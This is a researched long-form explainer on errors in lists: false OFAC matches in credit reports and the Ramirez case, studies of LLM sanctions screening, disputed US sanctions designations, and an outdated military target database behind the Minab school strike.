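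Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had asked for their files in the first seven months of 2011. Like him, they had received a copy of their file without the alert, and a separate letter about the alert that did not explain how to dispute it. They claimed that TransUnion had failed to use reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate, and that both mailings broke disclosure law. A jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

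The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The question was standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court, which requires having suffered a concrete harm. The majority found that 1,853 members of the class had standing on the claim about accuracy because TransUnion had sent their reports to potential lenders, and it compared their injury to defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true, but the Court thought being labelled a potential terrorist was close enough to being labelled a terrorist.

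The other 6,332 people had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent those files to any lender during the period in question. The Court held that an inaccurate record that nobody else sees is not a concrete harm, and that the risk of someone seeing it later cannot support a claim for damages. Only Ramirez had standing to sue over the mailings, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them. *Sergio Ramirez v. Trans Union LLC* (2021), a short Ninth Circuit order issued that August, sent the case back to the trial court.

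The majority assumed for the sake of argument that TransUnion's matching had broken the law. But under the ruling, people with a false alert on file generally cannot win damages in federal court until a lender has seen it. The risk to the 6,332 does not look remote, since TransUnion had sent out 23% of the class's reports in seven months. The appeals court in *Elhady v. Kable* had reasoned similarly about the secret terrorist watchlist a few months earlier.

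This was a match error. TransUnion's matcher ignored most of what the list contained, although the entries for the two listed men held enough detail to rule Ramirez out. Unlike the Plymouth traffic stop, the case involved no faulty entry, and whether the two men belonged on the list was not at issue. The problem may not have ended with the case. In a lawsuit before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, a man who applied for a mortgage in 2019 alleged that his credit report included the OFAC record of a Mexican resident with a very different name, birth date and address.

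### Strict liability and over-blocking

American sanctions law imposes strict liability, so a company that deals with a listed person can face a civil penalty even if it was careful and did not know the person was listed. Alessa gives the maximum penalty as $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Companies screen customers to try to avoid such dealings, though the law does not itself require screening.

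A rough calculation shows why that makes them over-cautious. Suppose a bank expects to earn $200 from an ordinary customer and fears the $377,700 penalty. If it considers only its own money, it should turn away any customer whose chance of being on the list is greater than about 1 in 1,900. Actual penalties are often far below the maximum, and OFAC takes a company's precautions into account, so the real threshold should be less extreme. But the calculation leaves out the harm to an innocent person who is refused a mortgage or a car, because the bank does not bear it. The same fear of fines created the market for TransUnion's alerts.

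A company can investigate a match instead of refusing service, but this shifts much of the work to the customer. When someone with a common name triggers an alert, WFG Wiki's *SDN Hits*, a title insurer's guidance for property sales, recommends getting a statement, preferably under oath, that covers the person's spouse, children and every past address. It also recommends collecting their driving licence, birth certificate and passport, and then phoning OFAC "in an abundance of caution".

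Calling OFAC's hotline about a possible match is now less useful. OFAC used to advise companies to call when several details matched. It revised that guidance in September 2026, announcing the change in *Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations; Counter Terrorism Designation* (2026). OFAC now acknowledges that many alerts are false and allows a company to proceed if it can "reasonably determine the match is not valid", but says it does not confirm matches or false positives. The permission to proceed should reduce over-blocking, but a nervous compliance officer who can no longer get an official answer may well refuse more people. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

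False alerts burden some groups more than others because the list contains more names common in those groups. In a brief to the Supreme Court in the Ramirez case, UC Berkeley (2021) argued that false alerts fall disproportionately on people of colour and may do particular harm to non-citizens. A screening system can produce this result without using race or nationality if its list has many Spanish, Arabic, Russian or Persian names and it matches on names alone.

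### Can language models do better?

Large language models can use knowledge that a count of edits leaves out, such as that "Int'l" means "International" or that two similar surnames are different names. Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested how much this helps in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* Both work at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in the paper are their own.

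They took 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with an identical copy, a random other entry, a plausible variant, and a near miss that referred to something else. For Havin Bank Limited, the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the near miss was "Haven Banking Co." They used GPT-4o to help write the variants and near misses. They then gave all 2,756 pairs to a larger and a smaller model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Amazon Nova families. Each model scored every pair from 0 to 100.

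For comparison, they ran several fuzzy methods on the same pairs. The best was a weighted combination of methods, applied to names and addresses that they had first normalised with dozens of rules. Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger language models produced on average 92% fewer false positives than this combination and detected 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models detected just as many and cut false positives by 80%. Without the normalisation, the gain in detection was 40%, so recognising abbreviations that simple rules can handle accounted for much of the models' apparent advantage. The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, which made the choice of threshold far less important.

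The drawback is speed. The larger models took an average of three minutes to compare 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. At that rate, checking one new customer against 17,000 names would take more than two hours, so a faster method has to shorten the list first. Allen and Hatfield propose a cascade, in which fuzzy matching decides the easy cases and only pairs scoring between 45 and 98 go to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and by about half again with the fastest models. However, Allen and Hatfield chose the two cut-offs by looking at results on this kind of data. They did not estimate the financial cost, or the staff time that fewer false alarms would save.

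The study left out people's names because the list contains so many transliterations of them, and all the entries came from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet. It therefore excluded some of the hardest cases, including the one in *Ramirez*. The cascade would not have helped Ramirez, because it accepts an exact match at the first step, so the case of a man with the same name as a listed person would never reach the language model.

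*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) uses real records from 293 sources, including records of people. For most of its 755,540 pairs of records, analysts had already judged whether both referred to the same person or thing. On samples of these pairs, a rule-based matcher wrongly joined two different entities in 14.1% of pairs, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. But the rules missed a true match in 0.4% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for GPT-4o. A bank that mainly fears letting a listed person through might reasonably prefer the rules and accept more false alarms.

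A matching error can become an error in the list itself. Pakistan's list of proscribed people includes two men called Khalid Mehmood, who have different fathers and different national identity numbers. The rule-based matcher scored them at 0.98 out of 1. OpenSanctions, which supplied the data, merges many governments' lists into one database and uses such scores to find possible duplicates for its analysts to check. If an analyst had accepted this match, the merged list would have combined the two men into one entry, and every bank using it would have received the error.

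*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, invented 12,200 customers, 1,200 of them versions of people on the British and European Union lists. Fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 raised the alerts, and three open models, which a bank could run on its own computers, decided which to clear. A simple rule that compared dates of birth sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 on to an investigator. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9, mostly because they correctly identified surnames that were truly different.

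The models also cleared some listed people. Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass if it could be shown to miss at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule did, and all three passed. Huyut then found a mistake in the test data: 21 listed people had birth dates that the rule was right to treat as conflicting. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%, and none could be shown to meet the two-point limit. One model treated small discrepancies in a date as proof of a different person, although it had been instructed not to. Another often cleared an alert after judging that the name and date fitted. Huyut concludes that ordinary code should compare the dates and that a model should judge only the name.

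The first search missed far more listed people than the models did at the second step. Fuzzy matching found everyone whose name matched the list exactly, but only 69% of those with Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a method that compares learned numerical representations of names raised this to 74%. For a bank with many such customers, improving the first search would probably catch more listed people than using a better model at the second step.

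Rules on AI in screening are still developing. OFAC's new guidance covers which details to compare and leaves the choice of method to the company. From July 2027, an EU regulation will require "meaningful human intervention" when banks use AI in deciding whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer, and customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. Huyut points out that a model that clears alerts removes people from the decisions in which a listed person could be missed, and proposes that human reviewers check a sample of the cleared alerts. For wrongly refused customers, however, the alerts that the model does not clear matter more.

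The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, describes screening as a comparison of text strings, according to Sanction Scanner's *AI for Sanctions Screening*. That description may soon be dated. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) argues that models can identify people by context, such as a school or a former partner, as friends do in conversation. OpenSanctions is already changing what data it collects because of its experiments. More context should help distinguish people with the same name, but it also gives each entry more details that can be wrong or go out of date.

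### What better matching cannot fix

All three tests assume the list is correct. In Huyut's experiment, a model is right when it flags a customer who is on the list, whether or not that person should be there. A bank could adopt the best of these systems, stop troubling people like Ramirez, and still freeze the accounts of people whom a government had listed by mistake. It would probably freeze more of them. A wrongly listed man called Abd al-Rahman who spells his name the Turkish way has about a 31% chance of escaping the fuzzy search, and a better search takes that chance away. Poor matching also lets rightly listed people escape, so this is not an argument for it.

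Sanctions lists contain errors and outdated entries. OFAC corrected mistakes in existing listings on the same day in September 2026 that it announced its new guidance, and Alessa reports that a modernisation effort has removed thousands of outdated entries. Not every removed entry was wrong, and a correction may only fix a spelling. But until OFAC removes an entry, a bank has to enforce it, even if the bank suspects the designation was a mistake.

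## Disputes over who is put on the US sanctions list

Banks screen customers against the US sanctions list, but officials in Washington decide who is on it, usually without warning the person or asking a judge. Since early 2025 they have listed international judges, a UN human rights investigator and Colombia's sitting president, and have removed several foreign politicians on good terms with President Trump. Critics say this uses a public list for private ends, which would make it list capture. The Treasury says it is protecting national security within the law.

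### How a name goes on and comes off

Most of the power to impose sanctions comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and issues an executive order describing whom the government may sanction. The State Department and the Treasury then choose the people and organisations to sanction. The United States has 37 such programmes, according to *How Trump's Treasury is shifting sanctions to punish his critics*, an NPR investigation (Michigan Public, 2026). Some deal with one country, such as North Korea, and others with a type of conduct, such as drug trafficking or human rights abuse.

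The terrorism programme is based on Executive Order 13224, which George W. Bush issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers people who commit or threaten terrorism, anyone who gives them financial, material or technological support, and anyone who acts for a person already listed. JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) distinguishes this status from designation as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, the label the cartels received. Congress gets notice before that label takes effect, and the State Department must review it at least every five years. An entry under the executive order has no scheduled review, so it can stay on the list indefinitely unless someone asks for its removal or an official decides to review it.

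Officials can put someone on the list if they have reason to believe the person meets the criteria, a far lower standard than a criminal court requires. They set out the evidence in a file, which is often partly classified, and publish the name with a short statement of reasons. Jacob Lew, who ran the Treasury under President Obama, told NPR that the facts behind a designation "had to be irreproachable". That was the department's own standard, and nobody outside the government checked whether a file met it. A listed person can sue afterwards, but the judge mainly asks whether the decision was reasonable given the government's file. The judge may also read the classified parts without showing them to the person.

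To get off the list, a person petitions OFAC, arguing that the designation was wrong or that circumstances have changed. OFAC, which also keeps the list, decides the petition. It may send questions, and it consults other agencies before replying in writing, with no deadline. Erich Ferrari, a lawyer who handles these cases, told NPR that petitioners often offer something to address the government's concerns, such as five years of audited accounts or the sale of an asset. The government can also remove a name without a petition and without explaining its decision in detail.

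### How one update closed an Italian email provider

On 26 August 2026 OFAC added five entries to the list under the terrorism order. They were Palestine Action, a British protest group known for breaking into military sites; Masar Badil, a pro-Palestinian network; two of its leaders; and Autistici/Inventati, a volunteer collective in Italy that had provided email, websites and blogs to left-wing activists since 2001.

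The collective's entry in OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License* (2026) gives a name, a street address near Pisa, a website, an email address, a founding year and a programme code, but no account of what the collective did. The identifying details also look careless, since the email address begins with "www.". A company comparing addresses exactly would probably look for the wrong account.

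The entry also carries the warning "Secondary sanctions risk" for foreign banks. They can lose their correspondent accounts (the accounts at American banks they use for dollar payments) if they knowingly handle significant transactions for the listed party.

PayPal cut the collective off the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation* (2026). On 28 August the Public Interest Registry, the American nonprofit that runs the .org domain, disabled autistici.org. The servers could still run, but browsers and mail programs could no longer look up their address, according to Autistici/Inventati's *Press Release* (2026). Banca Etica, an Italian bank, then suspended the collective's account. The Record's *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation* also dates this to 28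 August, while Stanciuc dates it to 1 September.

On 6 September the collective announced that it was closing because it feared legal and financial trouble for anyone connected with it. It hosted roughly 10,000 blogs and 1,500 websites, and ran 16,000 mailboxes and 5,500 mailing lists. Anne Roth, an adviser to the Left party in the German parliament, had kept a blog there since 2007. When she spoke to The Record, people could still read her posts, but she could not manage them.

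Nothing suggests that PayPal, the registry or the bank saw the evidence against the collective, and none of them needed to. The registry said the law required it to suspend the domain, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down over US sanctions*. In its *Anti-Abuse Policy*, the registry promises to follow due process and weigh collateral damage, but the policy concerns abuse of domain names, and a sanctions listing leaves an American company much less discretion. Still, OFAC had issued a licence that let companies wind down their dealings with the collective until 25 September. The registry could at least have asked whether the licence allowed it to keep the domain working for four more weeks while people retrieved their email.

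Banca Etica had more choice, because an American designation has no direct force in Italian law. It still suspended the account, while saying that it "strongly condemns the use of OFAC listings for political purposes". The bank had identified the right customer, so better name matching would not have changed the outcome.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that giving in to financial pressure is a choice when no law requires it. That is legally correct, but a bank that loses access to dollar payments harms all its other customers, so a small bank has little choice. EDRi also wants the European Union to extend its Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. An extension might protect a bank legally in Europe, but the bank could still lose its correspondent accounts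 in New York.

The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who is also under US sanctions, later told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

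### Critics added and allies removed

The main evidence for capture comes from the NPR investigation published in March 2026. It describes sanctions on people who had criticised or ruled against Trump or his allies, and removals from the list that former ambassadors could not link to any change in behaviour.

| Person | Official ground | Listed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven ICC judges and prosecutors | Pursuing Americans or Israelis without their governments' consent | February to December 2025 | Still listed in March 2026 |
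| Francesca Albanese, UN investigator | Helping the ICC to do so | July 2025 | A court suspended the sanctions in May 2026; another allowed them back in June |
| Alexandre de Moraes, Brazilian judge | Human rights abuse | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Gustavo Petro, then president of Colombia | Drug trafficking | October 2025 | Still listed in March 2026 |
| Antal Rogán, Hungarian minister | Corruption | January 2025 | April 2025 |
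| Horacio Cartes, former president of Paraguay | Corruption | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Milorad Dodik, Bosnian Serb leader | Corruption and undermining a peace agreement | 2017, and again in 2022 | October 2025 |

The timing of the additions suggests that they may have been politically motivated. De Moraes was leading the trial of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president and a Trump supporter, on charges of attempting a coup. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the sanctions, he accused the judge of censorship and arbitrary detention, and named the prosecution of Bolsonaro as one of the abuses. After the court convicted Bolsonaro in September, the Treasury also sanctioned the judge's wife. The Treasury added Petro a month after he told the UN General Assembly that American strikes on boats in the Caribbean were illegal, and days after he called one of them murder. Petro denies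 the drug allegation and says Colombia seized more cocaine under his government than under any other.

NPR also reports that in March 2026, after Spain's prime minister condemned the American attacks on Iran, Trump said, "I told Scott to cut off all dealings with Spain." No Spanish official had been added to the list as a result when NPR published its report, but the remark suggests that Trump sees the Treasury's powers as a way to answer criticism.

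NPR's account of the removals relies heavily on former ambassadors. Marc Ostfield, who served in Paraguay until 2025, saw no clear change in the conduct for which the Treasury had listed Cartes, which allegedly included vote-buying and collecting bribes at Hezbollah events. David Pressman, a former ambassador to Hungary, said that Rogán's removal "had nothing to do with changed behavior" and guessed that it was a reward for Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's loyalty to Trump. Dodik posted photographs of himself inside the White House with the press secretary a little over three months after he came off the list.

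Both ambassadors, however, served under President Biden, and Pressman was defending a decision made while he was in Budapest. That decision came 13 days before Biden left office, so a supporter of Orbán could argue that the listing was the political act and the removal corrected it. NPR also picked these cases because they stood out from a list of more than 17,000 names. They are evidence of how officials handle a few prominent people, but offer little evidence about the rest of the list.

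### The Treasury's reasons

The Treasury told NPR that it would keep using sanctions, in line with the law, to "cut off funding to adversaries and disrupt illicit networks". Its fullest defence is in *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks*, which accompanies the August 2026 designations. The department says there that nobody faces American sanctions for "political speech or other constitutionally protected activities", that sanctions are meant to change behaviour, and that it is willing to remove people from the list.

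The Treasury's assurance about speech may cover less than it appears to, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Much of what foreigners say in their own countries is therefore not constitutionally protected activity under US law. The Treasury may well intend broader protection, but a listed foreigner could have trouble holding it to that.

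The Treasury's grounds are stronger for some of the August entries than for others. The department says Palestine Action's supporters have injured police officers and done millions of dollars' worth of damage to military equipment. The executive order's definition of terrorism includes acts that endanger property and aim to coerce a government. Britain had already banned the group as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the UK Supreme Court was due to hear an appeal over the ban.

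Masar Badil's entry depends on earlier ones. The United States designated the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), an armed group, in 1997. In October 2024, the Biden administration and Canada sanctioned Samidoun, a prisoners' solidarity network, as a front for the PFLP. Gerald Steinberg of the research group NGO Monitor praised the Samidoun listing in the Washington Examiner's *Treasury Department sanctions group linked to Palestinian terrorism* for recognising the danger of "NGO facades". The Treasury now says that Masar Badil is a front for Samidoun, with shared leaders and fundraising. It also cited Samidoun when it sanctioned organisers of aid flotillas to Gaza. An error in the Samidoun entry would therefore affect several others. Because this policy began under Biden, it is poor evidence that Trump has captured the list.

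Autistici/Inventati is accused of supplying "technological support" for terrorism. The State Department linked its services to groups involved in sabotage of European railways and energy systems and in attacks on American pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. The Record notes that the department did not accuse the collective of organising the sabotage or the attacks. Internet Society Italy's *Disabling of the autistici.org domain name by PIR* (2026), a letter of protest to the registry, says there is no evidence that the collective took part in or supported terrorism.

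Large commercial email companies also have violent customers but are not sanctioned for it. The Treasury says the collective is different because it vets its users and serves only people who share its politics, including the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the European Union also lists as a terrorist group. The collective agrees that it selects projects by their principles. But it could choose to host anti-fascists without knowing that a particular user was planning an attack, and the published statements do not show that it knew. The collective says Italian courts have cleared it in every past case over what its users did.

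Bessent has promised to use "the full weight of our economic tools" against far-left extremists and those who enable them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many security experts consider the focus on the far left disproportionate. Arnold & Porter (2026) warned clients that counterterrorism powers were becoming "flexible domestic enforcement tools". *How the Trump administration is using a post-9/11 counterterrorism tool at home*, an NPR report from 1 December (Yousef, 2026), describes growing evidence of the same shift. Listing a foreign group can directly affect Americans, who are then barred from donating to it or using its services.

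### What the courts have done

Albanese's family sued in February 2026, arguing that the sanctions kept her from her property in the United States and violated her right to free speech. In May a federal judge blocked the sanctions, writing that Albanese had "done nothing more than speak", as Common Dreams' *'Albanese Has Done Nothing More Than Speak!'* (2026) reported.

The block lasted about a month. On 15 June an appeals court in Washington let the government restore the sanctions while the case, *Cali v. Trump*, continues. The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group that had filed a brief supporting the government, welcomed the order in *DC Circuit Allows Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official To Go Into Effect*, calling it a victory for American sovereignty and for the president's constitutional authority to defend the country's allies. The order leaves the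 free-speech question for later.

Americans who work with listed people have an easier route into court, because their own constitutional rights are not in doubt. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the ICC order against two American human rights advocates who had worked with the prosecutor. A year later, two American nonprofits sued, arguing that the ICC sanctions muzzle advocacy for Palestinians (Haq, 2026, *US nonprofits sue Trump administration over ICC sanctions that ‘muzzle Palestine advocacy’*). A win for such plaintiffs protects their own activities, but the judge or prosecutor they work with stays on the list, and banks continue to refuse that person's business.

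### Capture or a change of policy?

Elected governments are entitled to change their sanctions policy. The Intercept (2025) calls the sanctions power "effectively unregulated" and notes that Biden's attempt to reform it achieved very little. Whether an entry counts as list capture depends on the list's stated purpose, and by that measure the ICC entries are not capture. The order behind them is openly meant to stop the court from pursuing Americans and Israelis, which the listed judges and prosecutors were doing. That holds even if one thinks the policy is a disgraceful attack on an independent court. Albanese is a harder case, because the order covers people who directly assist the court's efforts, and her lawyers say she only spoke.

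The Treasury put de Moraes and Petro on the list under programmes with older and narrower purposes. A useful test for these programmes is whether officials would have made the same decision on the same evidence about an ally of the president. Cartes is a rough comparison. The Treasury had accused him of dealings with Hezbollah, which the administration calls a grave concern, and it removed him in the same month that it listed Petro.

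Removals are often better evidence than additions of whether a sanctions list follows its stated purpose. When officials add a name, they can say that the proof is secret, and outsiders cannot show otherwise. The Treasury says removal is meant to reward a change in behaviour, which outsiders can usually see. In July 2025 the Treasury accused de Moraes of a politicised prosecution. By December the United States had taken the judge off the list, although Bolsonaro had been convicted and the verdict still stood. The sanctions may have been used as leverage in wider talks with Brazil, which would be normal diplomacy, but the programme was designed to punish serious human rights abuse.

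On the public evidence, capture is the most likely explanation for the handling of de Moraes and a plausible one for Petro and the three removals. It is a weak explanation for Palestine Action and Masar Badil. For Autistici/Inventati, the government had announced its campaign against the far left in a counterterrorism strategy, so the dispute is about whether the collective meets the criterion of supporting terrorism. If it does not, the entry is a list error regardless of the government's motive.

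An inspector general could settle much of this by checking the files for whether officials opened Petro's before or after the UN speech, whether career staff recommended each decision, and how petitions from people without political connections in Washington fared over the same period.

### The *Kadi* judgments and the UN Ombudsperson

European courts have demanded much more from governments that freeze people's assets. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The European Union copied the entry into its own law and froze Kadi's assets without telling him what the evidence was. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the measure as it applied to him, because he could not defend himself against accusations he had not seen.

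The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on its list. He sued again and won. In its final judgment in July 2013, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid enough factual basis. If the authorities will not produce the evidence, the judges must decide without it. In Kadi's case, the authorities had produced none. In 2012, a federal judge in Washington had upheld Kadi's American designation, deferring to OFAC's partly classified file.

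Pressure from cases like this led the Security Council to create an Ombudsperson in December 2009. Someone on the UN's list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State can ask the Ombudsperson for a review. The Ombudsperson spends several months gathering information from governments and puts the allegations to the person, usually in an interview. The Ombudsperson then reports to the committee on whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council.

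That rule reverses the usual default, under which a name stays until the curator acts. In its first decade the office completed just under 90 cases, and about seven in ten ended in removal. People who apply are probably not typical of people on the list, as with travellers who complain about the terrorist watchlist. The removal rate is still high for a list that the Security Council had approved name by name.

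The office covers only one UN list and has no power over national ones, so it cannot help Albanese or Autistici/Inventati. It depends on governments to share their intelligence, and it does not publish its reports. The post was empty for almost a year from August 2017. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, who held it next, left in 2021 after complaining that the UN's contract terms did not make him properly independent.

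Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012, after the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, reviewed his case. OFAC kept him on the US list for another two years.

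## The Minab school strike and an outdated target database

Because military target lists are secret, the people inside a listed building cannot contest its entry, whereas people on a sanctions list can find their names and petition for removal. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been a school for about ten years, but American military records still listed it as part of the base.

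### What the Pentagon has and hasn't said

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 9 March he said he was "willing to live with" whatever the military's investigation showed, PolitiFact reported. By June the United States had still not admitted harming civilians, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war. It had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) attributes that statement, made on 19 May, to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

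The Pentagon has not released its report. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress cited in Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still secret on 26 November, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

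Most of the public evidence about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two who said the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The physical evidence supports this. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, says the missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, a missile that, as far as anyone knows, only the United States was firing in this war.

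A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime. The Americans could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school, and the missiles probably hit the location given in the target list.

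Reported death tolls also differ. Early reports relied on Iranian state media, and in March OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) repeated the figure of 168 deaths.

| Count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| OHCHR, March | 168 | Not given |
| The Intercept, March | At least 175 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen's July story | 182 | 168 |
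| Airwars, updated October | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's figure, which replaced the official total of 168, includes a six-month-old foetus. Airwars's count is the most reliable of these because it identified all 157 people in its minimum by name. The figure of 168 children and 14 adults may come from mistaking the earlier total for the number of children.

### How the school stayed on the list

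Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the rest of the base. The watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Just Security takes these details from New York Times reporting and satellite images, so they do not depend on anonymous officials. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school also had a website and had been visible online for years.

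In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody changed its entry. When CENTCOM's officers drew up coordinates for the strike, their data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still coded the school as part of the military installation.

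The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the building was separated from the base. Old imagery therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the fence and the sports field should have been visible in it, and an analyst did spot the change that same year. It seems more likely that later reviewers did not look closely, or checked only the database entry and not the building.

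Senator Tim Kaine (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked why the military had ignored the analyst's concerns. His letter draws on press reports, so it does not independently confirm them. He also treats the analyst's note as a warning that someone disregarded, but according to the Los Angeles Times, the people who needed the note never saw it.

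CNN's sources said that senior officers had seen other warnings, in databases, that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that they approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. As Cohen describes them, these warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, not what this building had become. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats this account from the same three CNN sources, so it adds no further confirmation.

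### MIDB and its delayed replacement

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and holds basic records on foreign forces and facilities. A facility's record gives its location, an identifying number and a code for its function, such as barracks or port. Staff still enter much of this by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, according to The Decoder. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

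MIDB was built for analysts who want to know what an enemy has. They can allow for a record's age, so an old record does limited harm when used this way. When planners use the same record to choose what to bomb, its function code becomes part of an instruction. The Minab entry was probably correct when first made, which makes this an unusually clear case of list drift.

The DIA's planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), should automate much of the updating, but it is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the old system. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not directly address either and described the work of the analysts assigned to the task as thorough.

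MARS might have prevented the strike if it had linked the 2019 note to the target entry, which would have required it to take in data from the tool the analyst used. Automation alone would not have been enough, because a newer database can still copy a wrong function code.

### Target vetting and no-strike lists

American doctrine sets out several checks between a database record and a missile strike. In target development, officers gather intelligence on a possible target and propose it. Vetting then checks whether that intelligence is accurate, and validation checks whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war. A military lawyer reviews the proposal, and a commander decides whether to strike.

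Only vetting directly checks whether the record is accurate. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will correctly conclude that the military may attack it, so, as Just Security points out, a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have exposed the mistake. Yet vetting is optional, according to The Decoder. Under the doctrine, officers are also supposed to use current data and review all sources of intelligence instead of accepting an inherited code. It is odd to require accurate information but leave the main check on accuracy to the commander's discretion.

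Nobody has established publicly whether vetting took place before the Minab strike. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but that review may have been less thorough than vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

The military also keeps no-strike lists of places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, embassies, places of worship and schools. Such a list is in effect a blocklist that protects the places on it. Officers can remove a place's protection if the enemy starts using it for military purposes, but they have to make that decision explicitly.

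A no-strike list can protect a school only if someone has recorded the building as a school. An analyst who relied on the Minab entry would have had no reason to add the building to the no-strike list, so a single wrong code could put it on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list. The no-strike list is not an independent check on the target list when both depend on the same record.

### What Maven and Claude did

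The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is software that combines surveillance and other intelligence to help officers find, choose and assign targets. More than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

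Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, was part of the system, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. This may partly be a difference in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it. But suggesting new places to bomb is a much larger role than sorting places already on a list.

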